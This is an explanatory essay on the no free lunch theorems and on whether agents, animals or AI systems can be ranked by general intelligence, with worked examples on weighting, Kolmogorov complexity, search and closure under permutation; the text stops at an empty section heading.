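# No free lunch theorems and whether minds can be ranked by general intelligence

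## Agents, environments and what it takes to rank them

A general ranking of intelligence orders minds of any kind from less intelligent to more. People assume that such a ranking exists when they say that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a frog, or that an AI system is more intelligent than a person, usually without saying at what. The no free lunch theorems in computer science give a specific reason to doubt this assumption. They show that if every possible problem counts equally, every problem-solving method does equally well on average, so the chimpanzee and the frog tie. Most people will want to reply that problems should not count equally. That raises the questions of how to weight them, whether a different weighting would change the order of the minds, and what must be true for a general ranking to exist.

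Even the claim that chimpanzees are more intelligent than frogs is open to dispute. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail claimed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in amount, and that apparent differences come from the circumstances of the test. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) recall in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* that most of the published replies were hostile. One respondent argued, against both Macphail and his critics, that without an agreed definition that yields a numerical scale, nobody can justifiably claim that species differ in their amount of intelligence, or that they don't. The review *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* accepts this and recommends comparing specific capacities that researchers can measure. Other researchers still defend the idea of general intelligence in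 animals. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, in *The evolution of general intelligence*, find the evidence from rodents and primates consistent with it, while *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* points to species with exceptional skill in one domain and poor performance in others.

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon remarked that no one would rank dolphins, moles, horses and bats on a single scale of locomotion. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* quotes him and responds that one can still measure speed or endurance, which matter a lot when one animal is chasing another. Both points are right. Ranking animals by speed may give a different order from ranking them by endurance, and ranking them by locomotion overall requires deciding how much each measure counts.

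The decision is easy to overlook if one pictures intelligence as a substance that minds contain in larger or smaller amounts. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted by ThePrint, calls this picture a folk idea that is very common among AI researchers but makes no sense from the standpoint of cognitive science. Performances do not have a natural order as amounts of a substance do, and defining them exactly helps show why.

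### Agents and environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and distilled them into one, which says that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is a rule, also called a policy, that picks the next action from everything seen so far. An environment is a rule that responds to the agent's actions with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. In a video game, an example from Alexander (2019), *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, the actions are the button presses, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the reward is the change in the score. The definition doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, and Legg and Hutter expressly allow it to be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

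Their small formal example is the Two Coins Game. Each round, the environment tosses two fair 50-cent coins, and before they settle the agent guesses the number of heads (0, 1 or 2). A right guess earns both coins, so the reward is $1 or nothing, and the observation is how the coins fell. One head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The expected reward is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is $0.50 a round for an agent that always guesses 1, $0.25 for one that always guesses 2, and about $0.33 for one that guesses at random.

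Now suppose that each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up 81% of the time and one head only 18%, so the agent that always guesses 2 does far better than the one that always guesses 1. Which of these two agents guesses better therefore depends on the coins. A third agent could count the heads and change its guess when the coins look biased. In the long run it would nearly match the better of the first two on either pair of coins, though it may lose some early rounds while it learns.

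Time causes a similar difficulty inside a single environment. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle after that. After 100 cycles the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer draws level at cycle 640 and leads from then on. Their solution is to admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's expected performance in an environment is then

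V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1,

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second and so on, and E stands for the expected value. How much a late reward is worth becomes part of the environment's definition, so the judge no longer has to choose a cut-off. That tidies the formula. It does not make the choice go away, because an environment that favours quick earners and one that favours explorers are now two different environments, and somebody still has to decide how much each counts.

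Alexander proved that no single environment, however clever, is enough to measure agents' intelligence, at least where neither the agents nor the environment involve chance. Suppose agent A acts in the chosen environment, and agent B is then built to repeat A's actions in order, whatever it observes. B earns exactly the same reward as A. By that one test, every agent would be just as intelligent as some agent that ignores its observations, and no sensible measure should have that consequence. In a different environment, B's fixed sequence of actions will usually fail.

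So a test of general intelligence needs many environments, and its raw result is a list of scores for each agent. Agents are harder to rank by lists than by single numbers, because one agent may score higher than another in some environments and lower in others.

### Dominance and averages

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in a second, B scores 0.6 in both, and C scores 0.5 and 0.1, then A and B both dominate C, and C is the worst of the three. Dominance doesn't rank A against B, because A is better in the first environment and B is better in the second.

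An order with such gaps, where some pairs can't be compared, is called a partial order. In a total order, one of any two agents ranks above the other, or they tie if the ranking is based on scores. People who call one mind more intelligent than another without qualification usually have a total order in mind. Any partial order can be extended to a total one, but usually in more than one way. Here, the orders A, B, C and B, A, C are both consistent with all the dominance relations.

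The usual way to choose is by weighted average. The first task gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the second gets 1 − w. A's average is 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), or 0.2 + 0.7w, and B's is 0.6 whatever the weight. A has the higher average only if the first task carries more than 4/7 of the weight, or about 57%.

| Weight of the first task | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.18 | B, A, C |
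| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | B, A, C |
| 4/7 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | A and B tie, then C |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.38 | A, B, C |

C is last in every row, and would be for any choice of w. Ranking by dominance requires no weights, and the result holds under all of them, but often neither of two agents dominates the other. A weighted average can compare any two agents, but someone has to choose the weights first.

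Suppose two agents differ on every one of ten tasks, and a coin toss decides which one wins each task. The chance that one wins all ten, and so dominates the other, is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%. With real scores, one agent winning every task is more common, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Still, each added task gives the weaker agent another chance to win one, and a definition of intelligence that requires a wide range of environments adds a great many tasks.

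Tests of real animals also rank some species and leave others unranked. *The lemur baseline*, a comparison of seven primate species on one set of cognitive tests, reports that chimpanzees did better on spatial skill than every other species except baboons. On quantities, the only difference was that chimpanzees beat ring-tailed lemurs, and on communication the species did not differ. On causality, chimpanzees beat every other species, but much of that came from one tool-use task, which only chimpanzees, orangutans and a single ring-tailed lemur solved. Without that task, the only remaining difference was between chimpanzees and mouse lemurs. Leaving a task out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so most of the ordering on this scale depended on the weight of one task. Chimpanzees still come close to dominance across the four scales, though a statistical test that finds no difference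 does not show that two species are equal. Including the frog would be harder still, because its result on a tool-use task would mostly depend on whether it has hands.

One way to compare every pair of agents without weights is to rank the agent that wins more tasks higher, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose D scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 on three tasks, E scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and F scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Then D beats E, E beats F, and F beats D, each on two tasks out of three. Alexander treats the general problem as an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine finitely many voters' rankings of three or more candidates. He proved that only dictatorships, in which one voter always gets its way, meet two modest conditions. The result must respect a unanimous preference, and the result between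 two candidates must depend only on how the voters rank those two. Here a dictatorship would mean that a single environment decides everything, which the example of the reciting agent has already ruled out. With infinitely many environments, other rules do exist, but Alexander's construction of them relies on a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object of which nobody can exhibit a concrete example.

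Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages because they use the size of the scores and not only their order, but this also means the units can affect the ranking. Suppose the makers of the second task award twice as many points for the same performance. A's scores become 0.9 and 0.4, and B's become 0.6 and 1.2. A now needs more than 8/11 (about 73%) of the weight on the first task to win, up from 57%, even though neither agent has changed. Changing a task's scale has the same effect on the ranking as changing its weight, so fixing a common range for rewards, as Legg and Hutter do, already settles part of the ranking.

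The rest has to come from the weighting, which sets how much each environment counts when performance is averaged. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a survey of proposed tests, describes one proposal after another that stalls at this point. For instance, one group of researchers defined intelligence as doing well at a broad range of tasks and planned to compare AI systems in pairs, much as chess ratings do. They conceded that they did not know which tasks to include or how to quantify the importance of each. The survey counts these among the most central problems in building any intelligence test, which seems right.

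### Measuring simplicity by program length

Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, because any fixed positive weight gives an infinite total and a weight of zero gives a total of zero. Some environments must therefore count for more than others. One proposal is to give simpler environments more weight, as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does in assigning a single score to every possible agent. This requires a measure of simplicity that does not depend on what humans find easy.

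Program length is the standard candidate for measuring how simple a string is. A string of a trillion zeros is compressible, because a very short program can produce it by printing 0 a trillion times. A string made by tossing a coin a trillion times, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, will almost certainly have no pattern to exploit. It will then be incompressible, meaning that the shortest program for it is about as long as the string, because the program has to contain the string.

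The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

Here p ranges over programs, and U is the reference machine, the computer that runs them. U must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. Choosing U is in effect choosing a programming language. An environment is a rule, and a program can express any computable rule, so computable environments have a complexity too.

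Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Simplicity in this sense is rare, so a weighting that favours it differs greatly from equal weights.

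The obvious worry is the reference machine. A string that takes a line in one language may take a page in another, so is K a fact about the string or about the language? The invariance theorem gives a partial answer. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The constant c depends on the two machines and not on x. Because V is universal, some program q makes V imitate U. If V is given q followed by the shortest program for x on U, it outputs x, so the complexity of x on V is at most its complexity on U plus the length of q. The same argument works in the other direction with a program that makes U imitate V, and c is the length of the longer of these two programs.

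If the translators are 1,000 bits long, the choice of language hardly matters for long strings, since a string with a complexity of a million bits on one machine has a complexity within 0.1% of that on the other. But a string with a complexity of 20 bits on one machine might need as many as 1,020 on the other, and a preference for simplicity favours short programs. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines. However, even a difference of one bit per task, which the invariance theorem allows, can reverse a ranking. Suppose each extra bit halves an environment's weight, as in their proposal, and the two tasks that A and B faced have complexities of 5 and 6 bits. Once the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the first task carries 2/3, which is more than the 4/7 A needs to win, and A beats B by 0.67 to 0.60. On another machine the complexities might be 6 and 5. The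 first task then carries 1/3, and B wins by 0.60 to 0.43.

C loses on both machines, and would lose on any other. Anyone who wants to rank A above B has to say what could justify a weighting that does so. Ranking minds without weights requires finding out how many pairs of real minds are like A and C, and how many are like A and B.

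## Equal weight for every problem: the no free lunch theorems

Giving every problem the same weight seems to favour nobody. Equal weights put B ahead on the two tasks that A and B faced, but with only two tasks, whoever chose them may have favoured B without meaning to. The natural remedy is to average over every possible problem, which is the case that the no free lunch theorems cover.

### From Hume to Wolpert and Macready

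In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic can't justify it, because there is no contradiction in the sun failing to rise tomorrow. An argument from experience can't either, because it already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the earliest of the theorems as, loosely speaking, a formal version of this concern.

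The no free lunch theorems began in machine learning, the study of programs that learn a rule from examples. In the early 1990s, Wolpert's *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* proved that reasoning alone cannot justify the step from fitting past examples to predicting new ones. Schaffer's *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994) used a term from physics to state a version of the result, that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) gave the fullest treatment. Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) extended the idea from learning to search, and had more than 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised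 Learning* (2021), Wolpert credits the name to the computer scientist D. Haussler.

Objections came early too. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* accepts Schaffer's law but argues that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Judging that objection requires knowing exactly what the theorems assume.

### Learning from examples

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the learning theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, one of which is true. Suppose a learner tastes six of the eight kinds and has to predict the other two. Whatever it finds, exactly four rules fit the results, one for each way of labelling the two remaining kinds. Whatever it then predicts, one of those four rules makes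 both predictions right, two make one right, and one makes both wrong, so its average error across the four rules is 1/2.

The general statement runs as follows. Let X be a finite set of cases and f a rule that gives each case a label, 0 or 1. A learner A receives a training set S, which contains some of the cases with their true labels but not all of them, and it predicts the labels of the rest. Its error is the share of wrong predictions among the cases outside S. If all 2^|X| rules count equally, where |X| is the number of cases, then for every learner A and every choice of training cases,

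average over all f of error(A, f, S) = 1/2.

To prove this, we can take any unseen case x and pair each rule with the rule that differs from it only at x. Both rules in a pair produce the same training set, so the learner makes the same prediction for x under both and is right under exactly one. Its prediction for x is therefore wrong under half of all rules. This holds for every unseen case, so the average error is 1/2.

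Schaffer's law is the same fact, with accuracy measured relative to chance. Of the four rules that remain after six bowls, any learner scores 1/2 above chance on one, exactly at chance on two, and 1/2 below chance on the other, so the differences add up to zero. Schaffer calls generalization "a zero-sum enterprise".

Besides equal weights, the theorem assumes that all errors count the same and that only unseen cases count. The first assumption fails if learners may answer with any number between 0 and 1 and the penalty is the square of the distance from the truth. A learner that always answers 1/2 then has a penalty of 1/4 each time, while one that answers only 0 or 1 has an average penalty of 1/2, so the first learner does better even under equal weights. Wolpert pointed out in a 1995 working paper that some learners do better than others under such a penalty. The second assumption matters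 because memory is useful even when all rules are equally likely, provided that old cases come up again. If the test covered all eight kinds of bowl, a learner that remembered the six labels it had seen would have an average error of 1/8, and one that called every bowl tasty would have an average error of 1/2.

The theorem covers some odd learners. Scientists often choose between two learning programs by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the examples, training both programs on the rest, and keeping whichever predicts the held-back examples better. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts them worse. Both procedures turn a training set into predictions, so both are learners, and under the theorem they tie. Wolpert regards cross-validation as a formalization of the scientific method and finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would choose anti-cross-validation. He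 also admits that it is hard to produce an actual case in which anti-cross-validation wins. But such cases must exist, and its wins and losses balance when each is weighted by its margin.

In another of his examples, which is closer to the ranking of minds, two professors, Smith and Jones, each write a search program for any problem someone hands them. Smith's program has done better on most problems so far. One observer predicts that Smith will go on winning. Another predicts that Jones will win from now on, because Jones has been losing. If every possible pattern of future wins counts equally, both observers are right equally often. An intelligence test depends on the first observer's reasoning, because it uses results on a few tasks to predict results on the rest. Under equal weights that inference has no support, and a high score is evidence only about the tasks in the test.

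### Searching for the best point

Unlike a learner, which is given its examples, a searcher chooses which points to evaluate. Let X be a finite set of points and Y a finite set of values. There are |Y|^|X| functions f that assign a value in Y to each point in X. The searcher evaluates f at one point at a time and uses all the results so far to choose a new point. This description fits hill climbing (always move to the best neighbouring point), evolutionary algorithms and most other general-purpose methods. Performance after m evaluations can be any quantity that depends only on the values found, such as the highest.

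The search theorem of Wolpert and Macready states that for any two searchers a and b, any number of looks m, and any sequence of values y₁, …, yₘ,

Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a) = Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, b).

The sum runs over all functions, and P is the probability that the searcher sees exactly that sequence. If the searcher makes no random choices, P is always 1 or 0, so the sum counts the functions on which it sees the sequence. The theorem assumes that X and Y are finite, that f does not change during the search, that repeated looks at the same point do not count, and that all functions have equal weight.

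Wolpert and Macready prove it by induction on the number of looks. The argument reduces to counting when the searcher makes no random choices.

1. The searcher picks its first point x₁ before it has seen anything, so x₁ is the same for every function. It sees y₁ there only if f(x₁) = y₁. The other |X| − 1 points can have any values, so |Y|^(|X|−1) functions remain.
2. On all the remaining functions the searcher has seen the same thing, so it goes to the same second point x₂. That point is new, which means that nothing so far restricts its value. Requiring f(x₂) = y₂ keeps one function in every |Y| and leaves |Y|^(|X|−2).
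3. Every further look does the same, and after m looks |Y|^(|X|−m) functions remain.
4. This number depends on the sizes of X and Y and on m, but on nothing about the searcher. Every searcher therefore sees every sequence on equally many functions.

A randomized searcher is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones, so its sum is an average of their sums, which are all equal. Since all searchers produce the same sequences equally often, they have the same median, worst result and spread as well as the same average.

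If each of three points can have the value 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions, few enough to write out. The fixed-order searcher below checks points 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The adaptive searcher starts at point 2. If it finds a 1 there, it checks point 1 and then point 3, and if it finds a 0, it checks point 3 and then point 1.

| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Fixed order sees | Adaptive sees | Looks to the first 1 (fixed, adaptive) |
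|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | never, never |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 3, 2 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 2, 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 | 2, 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 1, 3 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 1, 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1, 1 |

Both searchers see each of the eight sequences exactly once. They find a 1 on the first look for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one, and they fail on the function that has none. Across the eight functions, they therefore score the same on any measure that depends only on the values seen.

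They don't tie function by function, though. The adaptive searcher is quicker on three functions and slower on only two. It saves one look on each of the three, but loses two looks on one function and one on the other, so the gains and losses cancel. Simply counting wins would rank the adaptive searcher higher. Each method wins on as many problems as it loses only if each win counts in proportion to its size. Wolpert makes this qualification himself, but people often leave it out when they summarize the theorems.

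Averaged over all functions, a searcher that climbs towards high values also does no better than one that deliberately descends, even when the goal is a high value. Wolpert and Macready calculate that after m looks, the share of functions on which a searcher has not yet found a value in the best 1% of possible values is 0.99^m, or about 5% after 300 looks. Any method, even a blind one, soon finds a good value on most functions because good values are scattered throughout them. Wolpert and Macready suggest this rate as a benchmark for real problems, since a searcher that improves no faster has not been shown to suit the problem.

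### Agents that act

Searching is a limited kind of action because looking at a point changes nothing. The environments in Legg and Hutter's definition can respond to everything the agent has done, but the same counting argument still works. A small case shows how.

Suppose an agent acts twice, going left (L) or right (R) each time. After each action the environment gives a reward of 0 or 1, which may depend on all the actions so far. A deterministic environment is specified by six rewards, one for each of the action histories L, R, LL, LR, RL and RR, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such environments.

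One policy starts with left, repeats it if the reward is 1, and switches to right if the reward is 0. In 32 of the environments the first reward is 1, and the second reward is then the entry for LL. In the other 32 the first reward is 0, and the second is the entry for LR. Either way, the second reward comes from an entry that has not been used yet, and that entry is 1 in half of the environments in each group. The reward sequences 0-0, 0-1, 1-0 and 1-1 therefore occur in 16 environments each. The total reward is 0 in 16 environments, 1 in 32 and 2 in 16, so the average is 1.

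The policy affects this calculation only by determining which entries supply the rewards. Any other policy also takes its first reward from one entry and its second from another, so it also averages exactly 1. For example, the switching policy and a policy that always goes left behave the same whenever the first reward is 1. In the 32 environments where the first reward is 0, switching gets more reward in 8, always going left gets more in 8, and the two tie in 16.

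Learning from a reward does bring an advantage in some environments. In four of the 64, each action has the same result every time the agent takes it. Either both actions bring a reward, only left does, only right does, or neither does. The table compares the switching policy with one that always goes left and with a contrary policy, which starts with left, switches after a reward and repeats the action after a failure.

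| Environment | Switch after failure | Always left | Switch after reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions pay | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only left pays | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Only right pays | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over these 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average over the other 60 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Average over all 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The policy that most people would call the most intelligent of the three scores clearly higher than the others in the consistent environments. It scores slightly lower on average in the other sixty, where the reward for an action depends on when the agent takes it or on what it did before, and this cancels its lead. Consistent environments become much rarer with more steps. Ten steps require a list of 2,046 rewards, which makes 2^2046 possible environments, and still only four of them give the same reward for an action every time. Every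 policy's total reward, averaged over all these environments, is exactly 5.

The argument extends to any fixed number of steps because an agent's history grows with each step, so the agent never faces the same history twice. If histories take the place of points, the agent therefore always meets the requirement that a searcher visit only new points. If the environment returns observations as well as rewards, each entry in the list becomes a pair of observation and reward, and the same counting argument works.

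Under this weighting, averaging over all environments leaves every agent equal, given finitely many steps, actions, observations and rewards. Even an agent that recites a fixed list of actions ties with all the others. This is technically a total order, but every agent has the same rank. The weighting has the same effect as tossing a fair coin for every reward, whatever happened before, so earlier rewards don't help an agent predict the next one.

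Wolpert doesn't claim that real problems all carry equal weight. He treats equal weights as a tool for proving things about other weightings. Some unequal weightings also make all algorithms tie on average, and *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact conditions.

### What the theorems leave open

Some differences between agents remain even under equal weights, and the most practical is how much computation they use. Wolpert and Macready count the points a search method examines and expressly leave out running time, so two methods can tie in the theorem even if one takes a second and the other a year. Taking computation into account would restore a ranking, but a perverse one. If all methods find equally good points, the best is the one that uses the least computation, and that is likely to be one that goes through the points in order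 and ignores everything it sees.

Counting only new points also hides the looks that many real search programs waste on old points because they keep no record of where they have been. Suppose that in the three-point example a searcher looks at point 1 twice and then at point 2. It finds a 1 within three looks on six of the eight functions, while the fixed-order searcher does so on seven. It is never quicker than the fixed-order searcher, is slower on two functions, and fails on one where the fixed-order searcher succeeds, so the fixed-order searcher dominates it. As with the bowls of oatmeal, remembering what has already been seen is useful however the problems are weighted.

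Returning to an earlier choice can also be the right thing to do. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses repeatedly among several machines that pay out at different average rates, and it can earn more by returning to one that has paid well. Wolpert and Macready (2005), in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, note that the theorem need not hold for such problems. The four consistent environments in the table form a small bandit problem with two machines, each of which either always pays or never pays. The policies' averages differ there even though the four environments have equal weight.

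Two searchers with equal averages can still differ in how badly one can lose to the other. The fixed-order searcher beats the adaptive one by two looks on the function with values 1, 0, 0, and the adaptive one never wins by more than one look. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction: one searcher beats the other by some margin on at least one problem but never loses to it by that much. Their own example has three points and three values. They also prove that such asymmetries cannot arise when the two searchers have looked at entirely different points, and they say that little is known about how common they are otherwise. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid large defeats could prefer the fixed-order searcher. But the adaptive searcher wins on more functions, so the choice depends on one's attitude to risk, which the theorems don't specify.

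Self-play is a clearer exception. A program plays training games in which it controls both sides, uses the results to pick a champion strategy, and then plays the champion against an opponent it doesn't control. Wolpert and Macready judge the champion by its payoff against the opponent's most damaging reply. In their smallest example, the player has two strategies and the opponent has two replies. Each of the four pairings has a payoff of 1/2 or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff tables.

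Suppose there is time for two training games. One method tries both replies against strategy 1, keeps that strategy if it earns 1 both times, and otherwise enters strategy 2. A second method tries one reply against each strategy and enters whichever did better, or strategy 1 if they tied. Only seven of the 16 tables contain a strategy that earns 1 against both replies. The first method enters such a strategy in all seven, the second does so in six, and always entering strategy 1 without training does so in four. This is a free lunch in the strict sense, a difference in average performance when all problems count equally. The search theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that performance depends only on the values seen, whereas the champion's score depends on payoffs that may never have come up in training.

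The advantage persists in larger games. With ten strategies, ten replies, ten training games and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give an average guaranteed payoff of about 0.123 for the thorough method, 0.100 for the one that spreads its games, and 0.091 for an untrained choice. Wolpert and Macready also claim that in self-play one method can be superior on every problem. In the game with 16 tables, the thorough method does dominate the other, doing at least as well on every table and better on one. But in their simulations of games with up to 50 strategies, it did at least as well on only about 62% to 74% of payoff functions, so its advantage there holds only on average.

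In evolution, too, the success of one species' strategy depends on what other species do. But nobody picks a champion from the results and enters it in a later contest. Wolpert and Macready conclude that the theorem still holds for biological coevolution, assuming as an approximation that a group of species never returns to exactly the same combination of strategies and population shares. They allow a possible exception for someone designing an organism to survive a major change in its ecosystem. The years after the change would then take the place of the opponent, and some design methods could be better than others on average.

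## When the theorems apply, and the dispute over equal weights

All methods tie when every possible problem has the same weight, and they also tie on some much smaller collections of problems. For search with finitely many points and values, mathematicians know exactly which collections these are. This matters for ranking minds because no mind faces every possible problem. A tie over all possible problems would mean little if some methods did better than others on the problems that minds do face.

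### Closure under permutation

With three points and two values, one of the eight possible functions has the values 0, 0, 1. Rearranging these values gives 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. A class of functions is closed under permutation if rearranging the values of any function in the class gives a function in the class. In symbols, F is closed if f ∘ π belongs to F for every f in F and every permutation π of the points in X.

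Suppose all functions in a class have equal weight and searchers never revisit a point. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all searchers then tie on every performance measure if and only if the class is closed under permutation.

The three functions above form a closed class. Whatever order a searcher uses, it finds the 1 on the first look for one function, on the second for another and on the third for the last, so its average is 2 looks. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) gives the general formula. Over all functions in which n of the |X| points are good, any searcher needs an average of (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) looks to find a good one. With a million points, that is about 500,000 looks if one point is good and about 1,000 if 999 are.

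To count the closed classes, we can sort functions by their histograms. A function's histogram records how many points have each value, and rearranging can turn one function into another only if their histograms match. The eight functions fall into four groups: 000 alone; 001, 010 and 100; 011, 101 and 110; and 111 alone. A closed class contains all of a group or none of it. That leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed classes, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty classes altogether. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, prove the general result:

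share of closed classes = (2^H − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1).

Here H is the number of histograms, which is (|X| + |Y| − 1)! / (|X|! (|Y| − 1)!). The share falls extremely fast.

| Points | Values | Functions | Histograms | Closed classes | Share of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 5 | 31 | 0.00047 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 10 | 1,023 | 0.0000076 |
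| 5 | 2 | 32 | 6 | 63 | 0.000000015 |
| 8 | 2 | 256 | 9 | 511 | about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |

Igel and Toussaint conclude that the theorem almost never applies to someone who cares about only some of the possible functions. This holds if the class of functions they care about is drawn at random, with every class equally likely. But nobody draws their problems that way, and equal weights for classes are no easier to justify than equal weights for problems.

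Their other argument is better because it starts from what real problems are like. In most search problems, some points are neighbours and others are not, and neighbours tend to have similar values. Suppose three points lie in a row, the possible values are 0, 1 and 2, and the value never changes by more than 1 from one point to the next. The function 0, 1, 2 obeys this rule, but its rearrangement 0, 2, 1 does not, so the class isn't closed under rearrangement. The same happens whenever the largest change allowed between neighbours is smaller than the full range of values. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) reports that results of this kind have led many researchers to conclude that the theorems matter little in practice.

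### Two ways to win

The four functions whose values never decrease from left to right are 000, 001, 011 and 111. They don't form a closed class, because 010 and 100 are missing. The table shows how many looks two simple searchers need to find a 1.

| Function | Searching from the left | Searching from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | never | never |
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

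On this class, searching from the right is never slower than searching from the left and is faster on two functions, so it dominates. It saves three looks in total but needs three more on the other four functions, so the two methods tie over all eight. On the mirror-image class, where the values never increase, searching from the left dominates.

Neither of these searchers uses anything it has seen, and the winner does better only because its fixed order suits the class. In other classes a searcher has to use its observations to get ahead. One such class has three functions, whose values at points 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 2; 1, 2, 0; and 2, 0, 1. The goal is to find the 2. Each point holds the 2 in exactly one function, so every fixed order needs two looks on average. But the value at point 1 identifies the function. A searcher that looks there first and then goes to the 2 needs 5/3 looks on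 average, while one that looks there first and then always checks the wrong point next needs 7/3. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, note that under a particular measure, such as the time to find the maximum, adaptive searchers may differ even when all the fixed orders tie.

Most people would call only the searcher that uses the evidence intelligent. But a searcher can also get a better average through a fixed habit that happens to suit the problems, so a free lunch doesn't prove that the winner is more intelligent. Testing on a wider range of problems would help, because a fixed habit is less likely to suit all of them.

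### Unequal weights

Igel and Toussaint extended the condition to problems with unequal weights. All searchers tie on every measure if and only if functions with the same histogram have the same weight, a property that Everitt and colleagues call block uniformity. Suppose 000 has a weight of 0.40, the three functions with one 1 have 0.10 each, the three with two 1s have 0.05 each, and 111 has 0.15. All searchers still tie, even though these weights are far from equal. The weighting may favour functions with many good points or with few, as long as it doesn't favour any location for them.

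No free lunch holds only if functions with the same histogram have equal weights. To prove this, suppose that 001 has more weight than 100. A searcher that goes from left to right gets the sequence 0, 0, 1 only if the function is 001, while one that goes from right to left gets it only if the function is 100. The left-to-right searcher is therefore more likely to get that sequence, and it scores higher on average under a measure that rewards only that sequence. The same construction works for any two functions with the same histogram and different weights.

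Block-uniform weightings are rare too. Eight weights that add up to 1 can vary in seven independent ways, but in only three if they must be equal within each of the four groups. A weighting drawn at random from a smooth distribution therefore has probability zero of meeting the condition exactly, just as a random point in a square has probability zero of lying on a given line. Igel and Toussaint describe such a draw as the "general and realistic scenario".

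A small departure from the condition changes very little, however. If 001 has a weight of 0.126, 100 has 0.124 and the other six functions have 0.125 each, searching from the right saves an average of 0.004 looks. Igel and Toussaint speak of a possible "free appetizer". The rarity results show that exact ties are unusual, but a useful ranking needs differences of some size. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) compares searchers that differ only in the order in which they look at points, and asks when an average over a closed class stops reflecting benchmark results.

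### Infinitely many points or steps

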